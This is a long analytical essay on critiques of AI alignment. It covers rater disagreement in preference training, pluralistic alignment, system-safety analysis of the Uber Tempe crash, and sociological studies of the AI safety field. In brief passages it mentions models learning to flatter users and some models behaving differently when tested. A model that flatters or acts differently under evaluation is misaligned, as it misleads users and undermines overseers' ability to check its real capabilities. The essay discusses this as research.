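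The final training step exaggerates the result. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. With the common form of this penalty, ideal training multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(gap/β), where β sets the penalty's strength. If the model used to give the two answers equally often and β is 0.1, the odds become more than 700 to 1. A 66% preference among raters becomes near-certainty in the model, so the minority will almost never see the answer it prefers nine times in ten.

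### What the raters are there to do

Pooling raters' judgments is a mistake only if the differences between raters were worth keeping, and that depends on the raters' role. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to more cases than the designers have time for. They may supply evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, so that their verdict counts because of whom they represent, even when the designers disagree.

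Suppose 70% of raters choose A, 30% choose B, and the designers pool their choices. If the raters' job is to apply the designers' judgment, pooling is harmless, because a rater who keeps choosing B has misread what the designers want. But if the ratings are evidence of a community's views, the split is the finding, and pooling hides it. If the raters have authority over the outcome, someone also has to justify the rule for counting their votes.

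OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, stated that the researchers were aligning the model to their own preferences. The researchers screened applicants for the rating work partly by how often the applicants agreed with them, with 75% agreement as a soft cut-off. If a similar test excluded the whole minority in the example, the recorded preference for A would rise from 66% to 90%, and the data would look highly consistent.

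In the same year, Anthropic's researchers instead chose not to define "helpful" and "harmless" and mostly let crowdworkers, people hired online for small tasks, interpret the words themselves. Coyne treats this as a case of raters supplying evidence, though the researchers also discussed hard cases with them in a chat channel, which allowed the researchers' own views to influence the ratings.

*Helpful, harmless, honest?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2025) criticises the practice of letting crowdworkers define the three criteria in its title. Anthropic's researchers chose these criteria because they were "simple and memorable", and warned that whoever deploys a system must take responsibility for how it defines alignment. Relying on crowdworkers' definitions passes much of that responsibility to the people with the least power in the process. It can also reward inaccurate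 answers. In one experiment the paper cites, raters preferred answers with factual errors to answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Raters also tend to prefer answers that match their own views, which helps to explain why preference training can teach a model to flatter.

Critics object to more than vague criteria. When a rater picks the less harmful of two answers, both may be harmful. The rater also sees each answer out of context, though the harm often depends on who receives it and what happens next. Information about a lethal dose could help a nurse but endanger a teenager in despair. A company can recruit raters worldwide and still collect a narrow set of values, because people in insecure jobs have good reason to give the answers they think a mostly American employer wants. Even an accurate record of their values would go out of date, and developers would then have to decide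 which changes in public opinion call for retraining.

These objections conflict, since developers impose their values on everyone else if they define harm and shirk a decision if they don't. The best they can do is probably to choose a definition, state it openly, and give other people a way to contest it. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues want something close to this. They accept that preference training has improved language models, and would keep it as one part of a wider design that also covers institutions and decision procedures. They also welcome a technical method that shows raters the simulated consequences of an answer before they judge it, which would partly answer the objection about context. Their statement that language models cannot reason no longer holds, but their argument about raters doesn't depend on it.

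Most of these problems would be familiar to a pollster. *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026) examines OpenAI's public technical documents from 2017 onwards and concludes that preference training is a mixture of survey research and content moderation. As survey research, it falls below the profession's standards, including those for defining the population under study and for construct validity, which is how well a measure captures what it is said to measure. A choice between two answers might reflect how polite they are when the developer wanted to know how harmful they are. As content moderation, it puts the rules deep inside the model, where outsiders can hardly inspect them. D'Alonzo and colleagues write that disagreements are "filtered or collapsed". The example shows both, since a screening test filters out the minority and pooling collapses it.

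Some developers now replace the raters with another model that compares the answers. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues cite an estimate that this costs a tenth as much. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, one such method, the designers write a set of principles and a model judges which answer fits them better. Coyne points out that the principles carry the designers' preferences, while the model's understanding of them comes from its training text. Society still enters the design as data, without developers asking its members for their views.

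### Modelling the disagreement, and what that leaves out

Alignment researchers have a good reply to the complaint about lost information. They can keep the disagreement and model it. This is called pluralistic alignment, and *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes it as a change of aim from eliminating disagreement to representing it. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues set out three versions in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). A model with Overton pluralism, named after the Overton window, the range of opinions a society finds acceptable, gives all the reasonable answers to a question. A steerable model takes on a particular perspective when asked. A distributional model gives each answer about as often as a chosen population would.

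In the example, a developer could fit one reward model for the majority and another for the minority, and record that the groups make up 70% and 30% of raters. This recovers all the information that pooling lost, but the developer still has to choose how to use it. The table uses the same illustrative numbers to show how often people would get the answer they would have chosen.

| What the model does | Majority | Minority | Everyone |
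|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives A | 90% | 10% | 66% |
| Gives A 66% of the time, as the raters did | 63% | 37% | 55% |
| Gives A half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Gives A to the majority and B to the minority | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Always giving A produces the highest overall figure of any policy that treats everyone alike, and giving A half the time does the most for the worse-off group. The data don't show which policy to prefer. Copying the raters' proportions makes sense for a model that simulates public opinion, but it would be an odd way to answer someone's question.

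Tailoring the answer to the user's group looks best by far, but the model has to work out which group that is, which some users may resent. Tailoring also suits only questions that concern the user alone. If groups disagree about whether a model should help spread a rumour about a neighbour, giving each user the answer they prefer ignores the neighbour's interests. Overton pluralism is hard to apply when a model has to act. A chatbot can lay out both sides of an argument about abortion, but an AI agent must either send an email or not.

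*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* reviews methods that fit reward models to individual users or adapt a model to a group, some using very little information about the people concerned. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a way to train a single small model to give several perspectives. An earlier system needed separate models for different communities and another to merge their answers. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) shows one reason it is hard to check that such methods work. It tested whether models adopt an organisation's way of making decisions or merely reproduce its results. In one domain, models that differed widely in how well they followed the organisation's process were about equally accurate, so a test of their answers alone would have missed the difference.

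Critics reply that disagreement is still an input, however well a developer models it. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* argues that even recent pluralistic work remains rooted in orthodox economics, where values are preferences that someone can record and a system can maximise. Keeping two reward models instead of one doesn't change that. The developer still decides which questions to ask, how to sort people into groups, and which row of the table to use. The solutionism trap also recurs here, because a rater who thinks a chatbot should not advise parents in a custody dispute at all can only say which piece of advice is better.

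Coyne's idea of authority shows what would have to change. One of Coyne's examples is jury learning, a method that models every rater in a dataset and lets the person using the system choose which groups should decide a case, and in what proportions. Coyne counts this as giving raters authority because it matters who they are. But that authority seems weak, since the person who chose the jury can choose another if they dislike the verdict. Elsewhere Coyne sets a stricter condition, that designers who have delegated a decision should stay at arm's length from it. Some developers have gone a little further and let the public help write a model's principles.

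The rejoinder is right about who is in control, but pluralistic methods can still be useful. A minority that gets its preferred answer 90% of the time is better off than one that gets it 10% of the time, whoever chose the rule. Being treated as an input isn't always an insult either, since a vote is an input to a counting rule that hardly any of the voters wrote. But voters can elect people who will change the rule, while a rater who objects to a question can usually only skip it or quit.

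## Safety as a property of organisations and whole systems

Some engineers in system safety, who have studied software accidents for decades, share the sociologists' complaint. Their best-known theorist is Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Several researchers now apply her ideas to AI, including Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) does the same. Its title adapts *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 attack on the car industry. AUC is a common score for how well a model sorts things into classes, so the title means that no score, however high, makes a model safe.

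### Reliability and safety

A component is reliable if it consistently does what its designers intended, under the conditions they designed it for. Reliability was a fair guide to safety when most accidents came from broken parts, but Leveson argues that it no longer is. Dobbe (2025) applies this argument to AI in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*. A reliable component can do great harm, as when a government uses very accurate facial recognition to persecute a minority. A system can also be safe despite having unreliable components. Weather forecasts are often wrong, but aircraft fly safely because crews receive fresh measurements and train for sudden changes.

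Accidents can happen even when every component works. Suppose a hospital's AI model correctly reports a dose in milligrams, and an infusion pump correctly delivers the number it receives as millilitres. Each passes its own tests, but together they could kill a patient. Safety engineers call safety "emergent" because it depends on how the parts interact. Inspecting each part separately therefore can't establish that the whole system is safe.

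Engineers usually ask whether they built a system to its specification and whether it was the right system to build. Kroll and colleagues argue that answering these questions doesn't generally reveal how a complex system will behave in use. They regard benchmarks, alignment training and filters as component improvements that are necessary but don't establish safety. Many technical researchers would accept this. Deciding what else to examine is harder, and sociologists who studied disasters had some answers.

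### Perrow, Vaughan and the unlearned lessons

In 1979, at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but someone had left the pumps' valves closed after maintenance. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape, while a light in the control room indicated it had closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

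The sociologist Charles Perrow thought some accidents were inevitable in systems where small faults interact in ways nobody can follow and each event sets off the next too quickly for anyone to step in. He called these accidents "normal" and thought extra safeguards might make things worse by adding complexity. Leveson argues that a safeguard can help if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the whole system and keep checking it against that model, but that redesigning the system to remove the hazard is better still.

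Diane Vaughan, also a sociologist, studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart soon after launch in 1986, killing all seven people aboard. A rubber seal had failed in the cold. Engineers had seen damaged seals after earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. A few engineers warned against launching in low temperatures, but the launch went ahead because of pressures at NASA and its contractor. Vaughan explained the accident by how an organisation came to judge risk, while Perrow explained accidents mainly by the structure of the technology.

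Kroll and colleagues draw on this work and later disasters for six "unlearned lessons":

- **Poor risk perception.** Organisations miss risks or underestimate them. One American healthcare program used patients' past costs to estimate how ill they were. Black patients had lower costs for equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated their needs, even though its developers were watching for bias.
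- **Incentives.** Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem of its 737 MAX was safe because it had worked on a military tanker. Pilots did not learn of key differences, and fatal crashes followed. The equivalent at an AI company would be a safety review with no power to stop a release.
- **Permanent rush.** Soviet leaders pressed for faster construction of nuclear plants. At Chernobyl, managers delayed a safety test until late at night so that nearby factories could meet their quotas.
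- **No bad news.** Silicon Valley Bank's own stress test showed that rising interest rates could hurt it. The bank's risk department responded by changing the assumptions in its model, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years later.
- **Safe components do not make a safe system.** Developers may add filters to a model and treat its test results as a substitute for managing the system around it.
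- **Kicking the can.** Designers leave hard decisions to operators, who then take the blame. A nurse who checks a chatbot's advice may be held responsible for its mistakes.

Chernobyl is also their main example for the fifth lesson, but it is a disputable one. They say investigators found no specific component failure and no departure from procedure. But the control rods had a serious design flaw that could briefly speed up the reaction as they entered the core, and accounts differ over which rules the operators broke.

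A list of disasters can't show how much factors such as deadlines and commercial pressure each raise the risk, because they are so common that many organisations with good safety records must have them too. Kroll and colleagues do cite research on organisations that stay safe despite unreliable parts, but they admit that little is known about whether popular remedies, such as documenting datasets and models, make AI safer.

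Kroll and colleagues take their most useful precedent from site reliability engineers, who keep large online services running and work with an "error budget". Managers agree in advance how much failure they will tolerate, and postpone new features once a service exceeds it. For example, a target of 99.9% availability allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. This shows that technology companies can bind themselves to slow down. However, companies lose money when their own services fail, which may not be true when their products hurt other people. Kroll and colleagues accept that outside pressure, such as regulation, is needed in those cases.

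### A hazard analysis of the Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the seconds before the crash.

The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded her previous positions, so it could not predict that she was crossing. It registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held off braking for one second, as its designers had specified. It sounded an alarm with 0.2 seconds left. The operator, who was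 streaming a television show on a phone, looked up only about a second before the impact. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

A component-level explanation would attribute the crash to the software and the operator, and good evidence supports it. Uber later simulated the crash with updated software, which began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided the collision. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. But the driving system had reported no sensor or system failure, and the delay in braking was part of its design.

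Leveson's method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), treats such a crash as a failure of control. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) quotes Leveson's view that accidents result from "inadequate control or enforcement of constraints" on behaviour that affects safety. STPA is meant to be used before an accident, and a related method, CAST, afterwards. The simplified analysis below follows the steps of STPA, but with hindsight.

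The analyst begins with the losses to prevent, which here are the death or injury of anyone on the road. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss under some conditions. Here, the hazard is that the car is moving towards a person and neither the software nor the operator is ready to stop it. The resulting constraint is that someone or something must always be able to stop the car in time.

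The next step is to map the control structure, which shows who or what controls what. Regulators set conditions for Uber, Uber's managers directed its engineers and operators, and the operator and the software controlled the car. Each controller also needs feedback. The software had sensor data, and the managers had in-car video of the operators.

The analyst then looks for unsafe control actions. A controller may fail to act, act when it shouldn't, act at the wrong time, or stop too soon or too late. The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why unsafe control actions might occur. The table combines these two steps.

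| Controller | Unsafe control action | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Delayed braking for one second in an emergency | Designers feared false alarms and relied on the operator |
| Operator | Did not brake or steer in time | Was looking at a phone; people are poor at monitoring automation that rarely fails |
| Uber's developers | Disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking | Its radar might interfere with Uber's |
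| Uber's managers | Cut the operators in each car from two to one | Wanted more cars on the road; a tablet had simplified the second operator's task |
| Uber's managers | Rarely reviewed the video of operators | Usually checked only after someone reported a possible violation; had no safety division |
| Arizona's regulators | Allowed tests without first reviewing a safety plan | Had no safety-focused approval process; federal self-assessments were voluntary |

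Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. Operators routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks and were trained to expect it, but the software's designers made no provision for pedestrians who intended to cross there. This apparent fault in one component was also a failure by the organisation to use what it had learned from operating the fleet.

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, used the Uber crash to test the categories of AI safety problems that Amodei and colleagues proposed in 2016. The crash could count as unsafe exploration, where a system does harm while learning, or as a case of an absent supervisor. Raji and Dobbe object that these labels miss what happened beyond the car itself. Uber had the means to supervise its operators but rarely used them.

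They go too far, though, in calling Uber's "inadequate safety culture" the official cause. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight and neglect of operators' complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to the company's safety culture. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight and the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Dobbe's earlier *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports the finding correctly, and blames the crash partly on a mismatch between the designers' and the operator's understanding of the system. According to *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), the operator believed that an automatic braking system was on when Uber had disabled it. But the NTSB ruled out the operator's knowledge of the driving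 system as a factor.

Both explanations are true, but they lead to different remedies. Better software would have prevented this crash, while a second operator or regular video checks might also have prevented a later one with a different trigger. After the crash, Uber changed the software, restored the second operator, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and set up a separate safety department.

The choice of explanation also affects who is held responsible. Prosecutors found Uber not criminally liable, as *What's my role?* (2024) notes, but the operator was charged with negligent homicide. Kroll and colleagues describe the operator as a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for a person who absorbs the blame for a larger system's failure. The term fits only partly, because the operator was breaking a clear company rule against using a phone.

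### Dobbe's reply and the 2026 report

Dobbe published the policy brief on AI in February 2025, a week after the first International AI Safety Report, and raised nine objections to the report. Dobbe argued that the report treated safety as a problem for technical fixes and confused it with reliability. The report's definition of a system covered models, interfaces and filters but left out users, and its definition of safety concentrated on harmful outputs. Dobbe also objected to the report's description of harm from malfunctions as unintended, because developers who know about a malfunction can foresee the harm and should not expect lay users to catch it.

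Other objections concerned design. Dobbe complained that people keep dividing the work into technical and social parts, and so neglect how the parts interact. Dobbe also objected that developers start with a finished model and add preference training or filters, when they should start with what a particular setting requires and work back to the model. General-purpose models suffer from what Leveson calls the "curse of flexibility". Programmers aren't limited by their materials as bridge-builders are by steel, so they can keep adding functions and patches until nobody understands what the software should do. Dobbe denied that bigger models are better, citing their environmental impact and the harm their errors do, and warned that safeguards added afterwards may be inadequate and come too late. If a model's unsafe outputs cannot be ruled out, the surrounding system has to tolerate them, or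 people should reconsider using the model.

Dobbe concluded that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, and that many safety-critical settings would do better with simpler systems. The objections about definitions and responsibility are convincing. The objection about size is weaker if it is about what models can do, since larger models have continued to improve, but the environmental objection doesn't depend on whether they improve.

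The 2026 edition addresses some of these points. Bengio and colleagues now define safety by how likely a system is to cause harm, and define reliability separately. They list STPA as a way to analyse risk, and observe that culture, leadership and incentives affect how risk policies work in practice. They also describe how competition can penalise a company that delays a release for more testing, and how dependence on a few models lets one fault spread through healthcare, finance and education. Dobbe and Abigail Jacobs, who co-wrote *Unsafe at any AUC*, were informal reviewers.

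The changes are limited. The definition of a system still leaves people out, system safety gets one row in a long table of methods, and technical safeguards have a section separate from organisational practices. In the Singapore document, Bengio and colleagues state more directly that most safety failures stem partly from problems in how organisations manage risk, and that safety audits of organisations are uncommon.

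The 2026 report also relies on defence in depth, using several independent safeguards so that one can stop what another misses. It illustrates this with slices of Swiss cheese whose holes don't line up. Kroll and colleagues criticise the Swiss cheese model because it treats failures as random. Suppose each of three safeguards fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. If every failure comes from a single cause that disables all three, such as a launch deadline, they fail together 10% of the time. Adding layers helps much less when the same managers can weaken all of them, as at Uber, where one organisation had disabled Volvo's braking, removed the second operator and neglected the video.

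### Do these methods fit general-purpose models?

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) requires a list of losses and a map of who controls what. These are easier to draw up for an Uber test car, which had one operator, a fixed route and a single purpose, than for a general-purpose model, which may have hundreds of millions of users and whose developer can't foresee everything they will do with it. Kroll and colleagues leave open whether Leveson's approach will work for AI systems, whose behaviour comes from examples rather than written procedures.

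Researchers have begun to apply the method to the risk that people lose control of AI, in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026). The 2026 paper derives a constraint that safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed a model's actual capabilities and autonomy. This is sensible, but meeting the constraint requires knowing what those capabilities are. Some models behave differently when tested, so the feedback that controllers need is unreliable. Uber's sensors made mistakes, but they didn't perform better during inspections than on the road. System analysis of AI therefore depends partly on technical research on evaluation and interpretability.

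The method probably works best when the analyst draws the boundary around an organisation. A hospital can work out what happens when its chatbot gives bad advice on a busy night. A developer can ask who has the authority to stop a training run, what they would need to know, and whether that information would reach them. But the hospital can't see a fault that affects thousands of other users, and a developer can't recall a model it has published for anyone to download. Dobbe would take this as a reason to keep such models out of safety-critical work. That position is consistent, but it helps only where someone can still refuse to use them.

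Kroll and colleagues also reject questions about risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, or from hypothetical future inventions, especially when these questions distract from risks in real systems. System safety gives good reasons to include companies and governments in an analysis of existential risk, but no reason to leave the risk out. Hazard analysis is meant to find paths to accidents that have not happened yet, and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* includes human extinction among the possible losses.

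### Is this instrumental treatment too?

Kroll and colleagues want social and organisational dynamics to be "first-order engineering concerns". They anticipate the critics' likely objection that this makes society one more item for engineers to manage, and warn against treating a safety culture as a component. They cite the sociologist Susan Silbey, who observed that engineers often think of culture as something to install, like an operating system. A junior pilot, for example, can overrule a senior one only where colleagues regard this as legitimate and the airline has already decided to accept the consequences.

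The goals of Leveson's approach to safety are not purely technical. *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains that the approach defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable losses", and that the system's stakeholders determine which losses are unacceptable. Kroll and colleagues want that decision open to democratic discussion. Their model is Nader, who insisted on counting harm to pedestrians when the car industry had dismissed it.

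They value diverse teams for a more instrumental reason, which is that people with different backgrounds notice different hazards. For example, most pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen, are much less accurate on darker skin, and Black engineers did much of the work that revealed this. The argument is good, but it gives no reason to include people who happen to notice nothing new. Kroll and colleagues defend public participation partly in the same way, though they also say that it requires a transfer of power and not just consultation.

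Using people in this way may improve safety less if the company wants dissent only for that purpose. In experiments, appointing a devil's advocate has had little effect when the dissent was not authentic or the rest of the group saw it as a formality. Critics need independence, information and some influence over the decision. In one study that Kroll and colleagues cite, a sociologist was particularly valuable as a critic of safety claims, which is still a service role but includes the right to challenge the question.

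Kroll and colleagues also ask whether putting social harms into the language of safety engineering would strip out much of their meaning. In Tempe, an analyst could have listed residents' lack of say over experiments on their streets as a loss, and included public consultation in the control structure as a safeguard. This describes a political complaint awkwardly, but it would at least have put the complaint in front of the engineers. Someone would also have had to count the residents as stakeholders, because hazard analysis does not by itself determine who the stakeholders are.

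## What social scientists find when they study the AI safety field

AI safety researchers also work in organisations, with funders, career paths and habits of judging evidence. Some social scientists study them for much the same reason Vaughan studied NASA, to find out how a group comes to take some risks seriously and overlook others.

### How the community makes knowledge

The idea of an epistemic culture comes from the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina, who compared particle physicists with molecular biologists. The physicists worked in teams of hundreds and spent much of their time studying how their detector could produce misleading results. The biologists worked at their own benches, and when an experiment failed, they tended to try a different procedure without working out why. Both groups did good science, so having an epistemic culture is not a defect, but it affects which mistakes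 a group will catch.

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, then at Princeton, applied the idea to AI safety in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). They began in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, was giving large sums to the field through the FTX Future Fund. Ahmed explained in *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink that the team started with this fund to see who worked on AI safety. Some recipients were computer science professors who used a grant to get out of teaching for a term. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that these professors never looked into the ideas behind the money.

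Ahmed and colleagues argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one community. These groups include effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can with their money and careers; longtermists, who think protecting the far future is a moral priority; and people who study existential risk. UC Santa Cruz's announcement of a later talk by Ahmed (2025) describes their joint work as "field-building", the community's own term. Ahmed and colleagues examine how recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other at four sites.

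Many people enter the field through career advice and web forums. 80,000 Hours, a careers service that grew out of effective altruism, ranks problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are. AI risk scored well partly because so few people worked on it. Ahmed points out that it is no longer neglected, so by the community's own criteria the case for giving it more money should have weakened. Most of the newcomers the team observed had studied computing, engineering, statistics or mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics. They read a small canon of books, such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and post research on forums that have no peer review, where others quickly build on it.

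Forecasting is the part of the field with the most obvious influence on politics. Members of the community estimate when AI will match human abilities and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. According to Hendrix, Senator Chuck Schumer went round the room at a forum on AI asking people for their "p(doom)", their probability of disaster. Nobody can check such a number against a record of past disasters, though forecasts of what AI will be able to do are easier to test. In 2024 Ahmed wondered what people who expected everything to change within three to five years would say once the time was up, between 2027 and 2029. AI has advanced so fast since 2024 that such short forecasts no longer look eccentric, although this progress is little evidence of whether catastrophe will follow.

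According to Ahmed, research papers present a problem that the community has already divided into engineering steps. Researchers find out what people value, encode it in a system and test whether the system behaves accordingly. Ahmed complains that it is very hard to point to measurable signs that this has made anything safer. In a companion project, members of the same team also asked alignment researchers what they do all day and how they know they are making progress. Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, announced that project alongside the main study.

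Prize competitions favour problems that someone can specify in advance. Delaney, in *AI safety prizes*, can imagine a prize for hardware that restricts data centres to running finished models, but doubts that anyone could describe a solution to alignment precisely enough to write detailed rules. As an alternative, Delaney considers a prize of perhaps billions of dollars, which a panel of safety researchers would award once they agreed that someone had solved alignment. The community would then be judging its own work. But it has also offered money for disagreement, as in 2022, when the Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its own estimates of AI risk.

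Ahmed and colleagues describe one community in depth and don't compare it with others. Particle physicists also have a few large funders and a habit of sharing papers before review, so these features alone don't show that AI safety produces worse knowledge than other fields. Harding and Kirk-Giannini examine a broad definition of AI safety that includes any research meant to reduce harm from AI. Under that definition, the community is only part of the field.

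### Has the field settled on technical fixes?

Ahmed's account of the community's remedies is most relevant to the charge of instrumental treatment. Ahmed told Overthink that the community accepts that companies will keep selling AI at scale, and looks for technical fixes within that future. Ahmed said it has taken other answers "off the table", such as not using AI for some purposes. This is close to the solutionism trap, except that a whole community falls into it through its habits. One fix Ahmed mentioned is watermarking, which marks a chatbot's output so readers can tell a person didn't write it. Ahmed considers this useful but isn't sure it would prevent any of the disasters the community fears.

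The claim is too strong as a description of the community's politics. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. The Center for AI Safety helped draft a California bill, SB 1047, that would have made safety tests mandatory and companies legally liable. Neither proposal is a technical fix. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) recount both episodes in a critical review of writing on existential risk. Ahmed acknowledges that some people in AI safety want to stop development altogether, but says they have little money.

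The claim fits researchers better. People in the field interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) proposed mostly technical remedies, though regulation came up too. The interviewer also asked whether each person's favoured research could backfire and what big mistakes the community had made. Ahmed wanted someone to ask the field's leading figures a similar question, about what everyone stands to lose if they are wrong.

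Even support for regulation can be instrumental, since someone could back SB 1047 only because it might prevent a catastrophe.

### What 81 papers take for granted

Bareis and colleagues studied the arguments instead of the people. On 27 September 2024 they searched two academic databases, Scopus and Web of Science, for work that mentioned AI together with existential or catastrophic risk or human extinction, or that discussed rogue or uncontrollable AI. They found 233 records, including 45 duplicates. They read the abstracts of the other 188, kept 110 papers, and dropped 29 of those during the full analysis. At least two of the three authors read each of the final 81.

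The social scientists were looking for background assumptions, meaning conditions that make a prediction plausible but that its author doesn't state or defend. Suppose someone predicts that AI will escape human control by 2040. The prediction may assume that investors will keep paying for data centres, that chips will keep coming from Taiwan and that no government will step in. Readers can't judge how likely these assumptions are if they are unstated.

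Many of the papers define AI by comparing it with people, using the Turing test, games such as chess or lists of human skills. A considerable share refer to consciousness, sentience or autonomy, and in one of these the long term begins when machines become self-aware. Bareis and colleagues object that authors tend to assume such mental states will emerge as software gets better at its tasks, an assumption that philosophers and neuroscientists have disputed for decades. A few papers don't define AI and start instead from what needs protecting. Bajgar and Horenovsky, for example, start from rights such as the right to life, which a self-driving car can violate as easily as a superintelligence can.

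The objection is a fair criticism of papers that rely on consciousness, but the main worry about misalignment doesn't depend on it, because a system could bring down a power grid without being conscious.

Calculations of when AI will get out of control, and how likely this is, are very common in the sample. Several papers cite a survey in which experts on average gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061. One philosopher argues that AI will have permanently disempowered humanity by 2100 at the latest. Bareis and colleagues report that another paper suggests one type of AI system could reduce the risk of catastrophe to about 0.05%. They argue that such figures make guesses look impartial and turn their authors into experts, and that claiming to reduce a risk by some percentage is also an implicit demand to act.

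Bareis and colleagues are right about false precision, but nobody who advises a government can avoid judging how likely something is. They conclude that the futures in the papers they studied are "wishful worries" that policymakers need not prioritise, which is also a judgement of likelihood, only without a number. That conclusion doesn't follow from their findings, because an assumption that an author failed to defend may still be true.

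Bareis and colleagues found that almost none of the papers they studied discuss the material, economic or political conditions that AI development depends on. Missing topics include disputes over chips, financial bubbles, climate costs and the concentration of infrastructure in a few companies. They don't give counts for each theme, so "almost none" could mean two papers or ten, but they do name exceptions. Thorstad argues that resource limits and the laws of physics will eventually slow AI down. Leggett compares an AI system beyond control to the corporate economy, which already manipulates people in pursuit of a single goal, a return on capital.

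Whether the omission matters depends on what an author is claiming. An author who writes that a system much more capable than people would be hard to control, if anyone built one, doesn't need a theory of the chip trade. But readers can then drop the "if" and start planning for the event as though it were on its way. Bareis and colleagues call this the "foreshortening of the conditional", a phrase they borrow from the philosopher Alfred Nordmann.

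A larger problem is the choice of papers. Bareis and colleagues included only peer-reviewed work because they expected it to be the best argued, though they knew that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. They admit that critics seem to publish elsewhere. Many technical researchers also publish elsewhere, on forums and preprint servers. The search terms also favoured papers about catastrophe over papers on topics such as the internal workings of a model. The sample includes a proposal to build humanoid robots as humanity's "heirs", but could easily miss the experiments that most safety researchers would call their real work. The finding is therefore evidence against academic writing on existential risk, but much weaker evidence about technical AI safety.

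The search is also more than two years old, and AI systems have advanced greatly since then. The slower hardware growth and declining research productivity that Thorstad pointed to did not prevent these advances, though they may still matter. Bareis and colleagues also wrote that nobody can prove or disprove these futures. That is true of a whole scenario, but researchers can now test parts of it, such as whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

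From the review they derive a heuristic, a list of questions to put to anyone who predicts disaster. Applied to the 2040 prediction, it would lead a reader to ask:

- Does the evidence of progress come only from games and benchmarks?
- Does the author switch from AI to AGI along the way, and what would prove that AGI had arrived?
- What kind of growth does the author assume, and why?
- Who owns the infrastructure, and who regulates it?
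- Does the author, or the author's employer, gain from drawing attention to the danger?

The questions are good, and they apply equally well to a prediction that AI is about to stall. But Bareis and colleagues did not test whether the questions separate good forecasts from bad ones.

### Gebru and Torres on where the ideas came from

Gebru and Torres make a separate and much stronger claim about where the goal of building AGI came from and whose interests it serves. In 2024 they traced that goal to seven connected ideologies whose initials spell TESCREAL. Transhumanists want to enhance human beings with technology, and extropians were an early branch of that movement. Singularitarians expect machine intelligence to advance beyond human control or understanding, while cosmists hope to spread through space. Rationalists try to reason better and mostly gather online. The last two ideologies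 are effective altruism and longtermism.

*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, traces the values behind AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century and holds that racism, ableism and similar attitudes remain widespread among those building AGI. It argues that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while talk of "safety" helps developers evade accountability.

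Torres, who spent ten years in the movement and worked on AI safety, told Hendrix that the profit motive explains why Google and Microsoft invested in AI companies, but not why anyone founded them. In Torres's account, DeepMind's founders started the company because they believed superintelligence would be the most important event in history, and Google bought it in 2014 in the hope of making money.

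Torres also warns that some longtermists use "existential risk" in an unexpected sense. They count a permanent failure to reach a technologically enhanced future as an existential catastrophe, and they count our enhanced descendants as "humanity". On those definitions, *Homo sapiens* could disappear without human extinction having happened. The warning about vocabulary is useful, but a person can want to prevent extinction in the ordinary sense without wanting a technologically enhanced future or the replacement of *Homo sapiens*.

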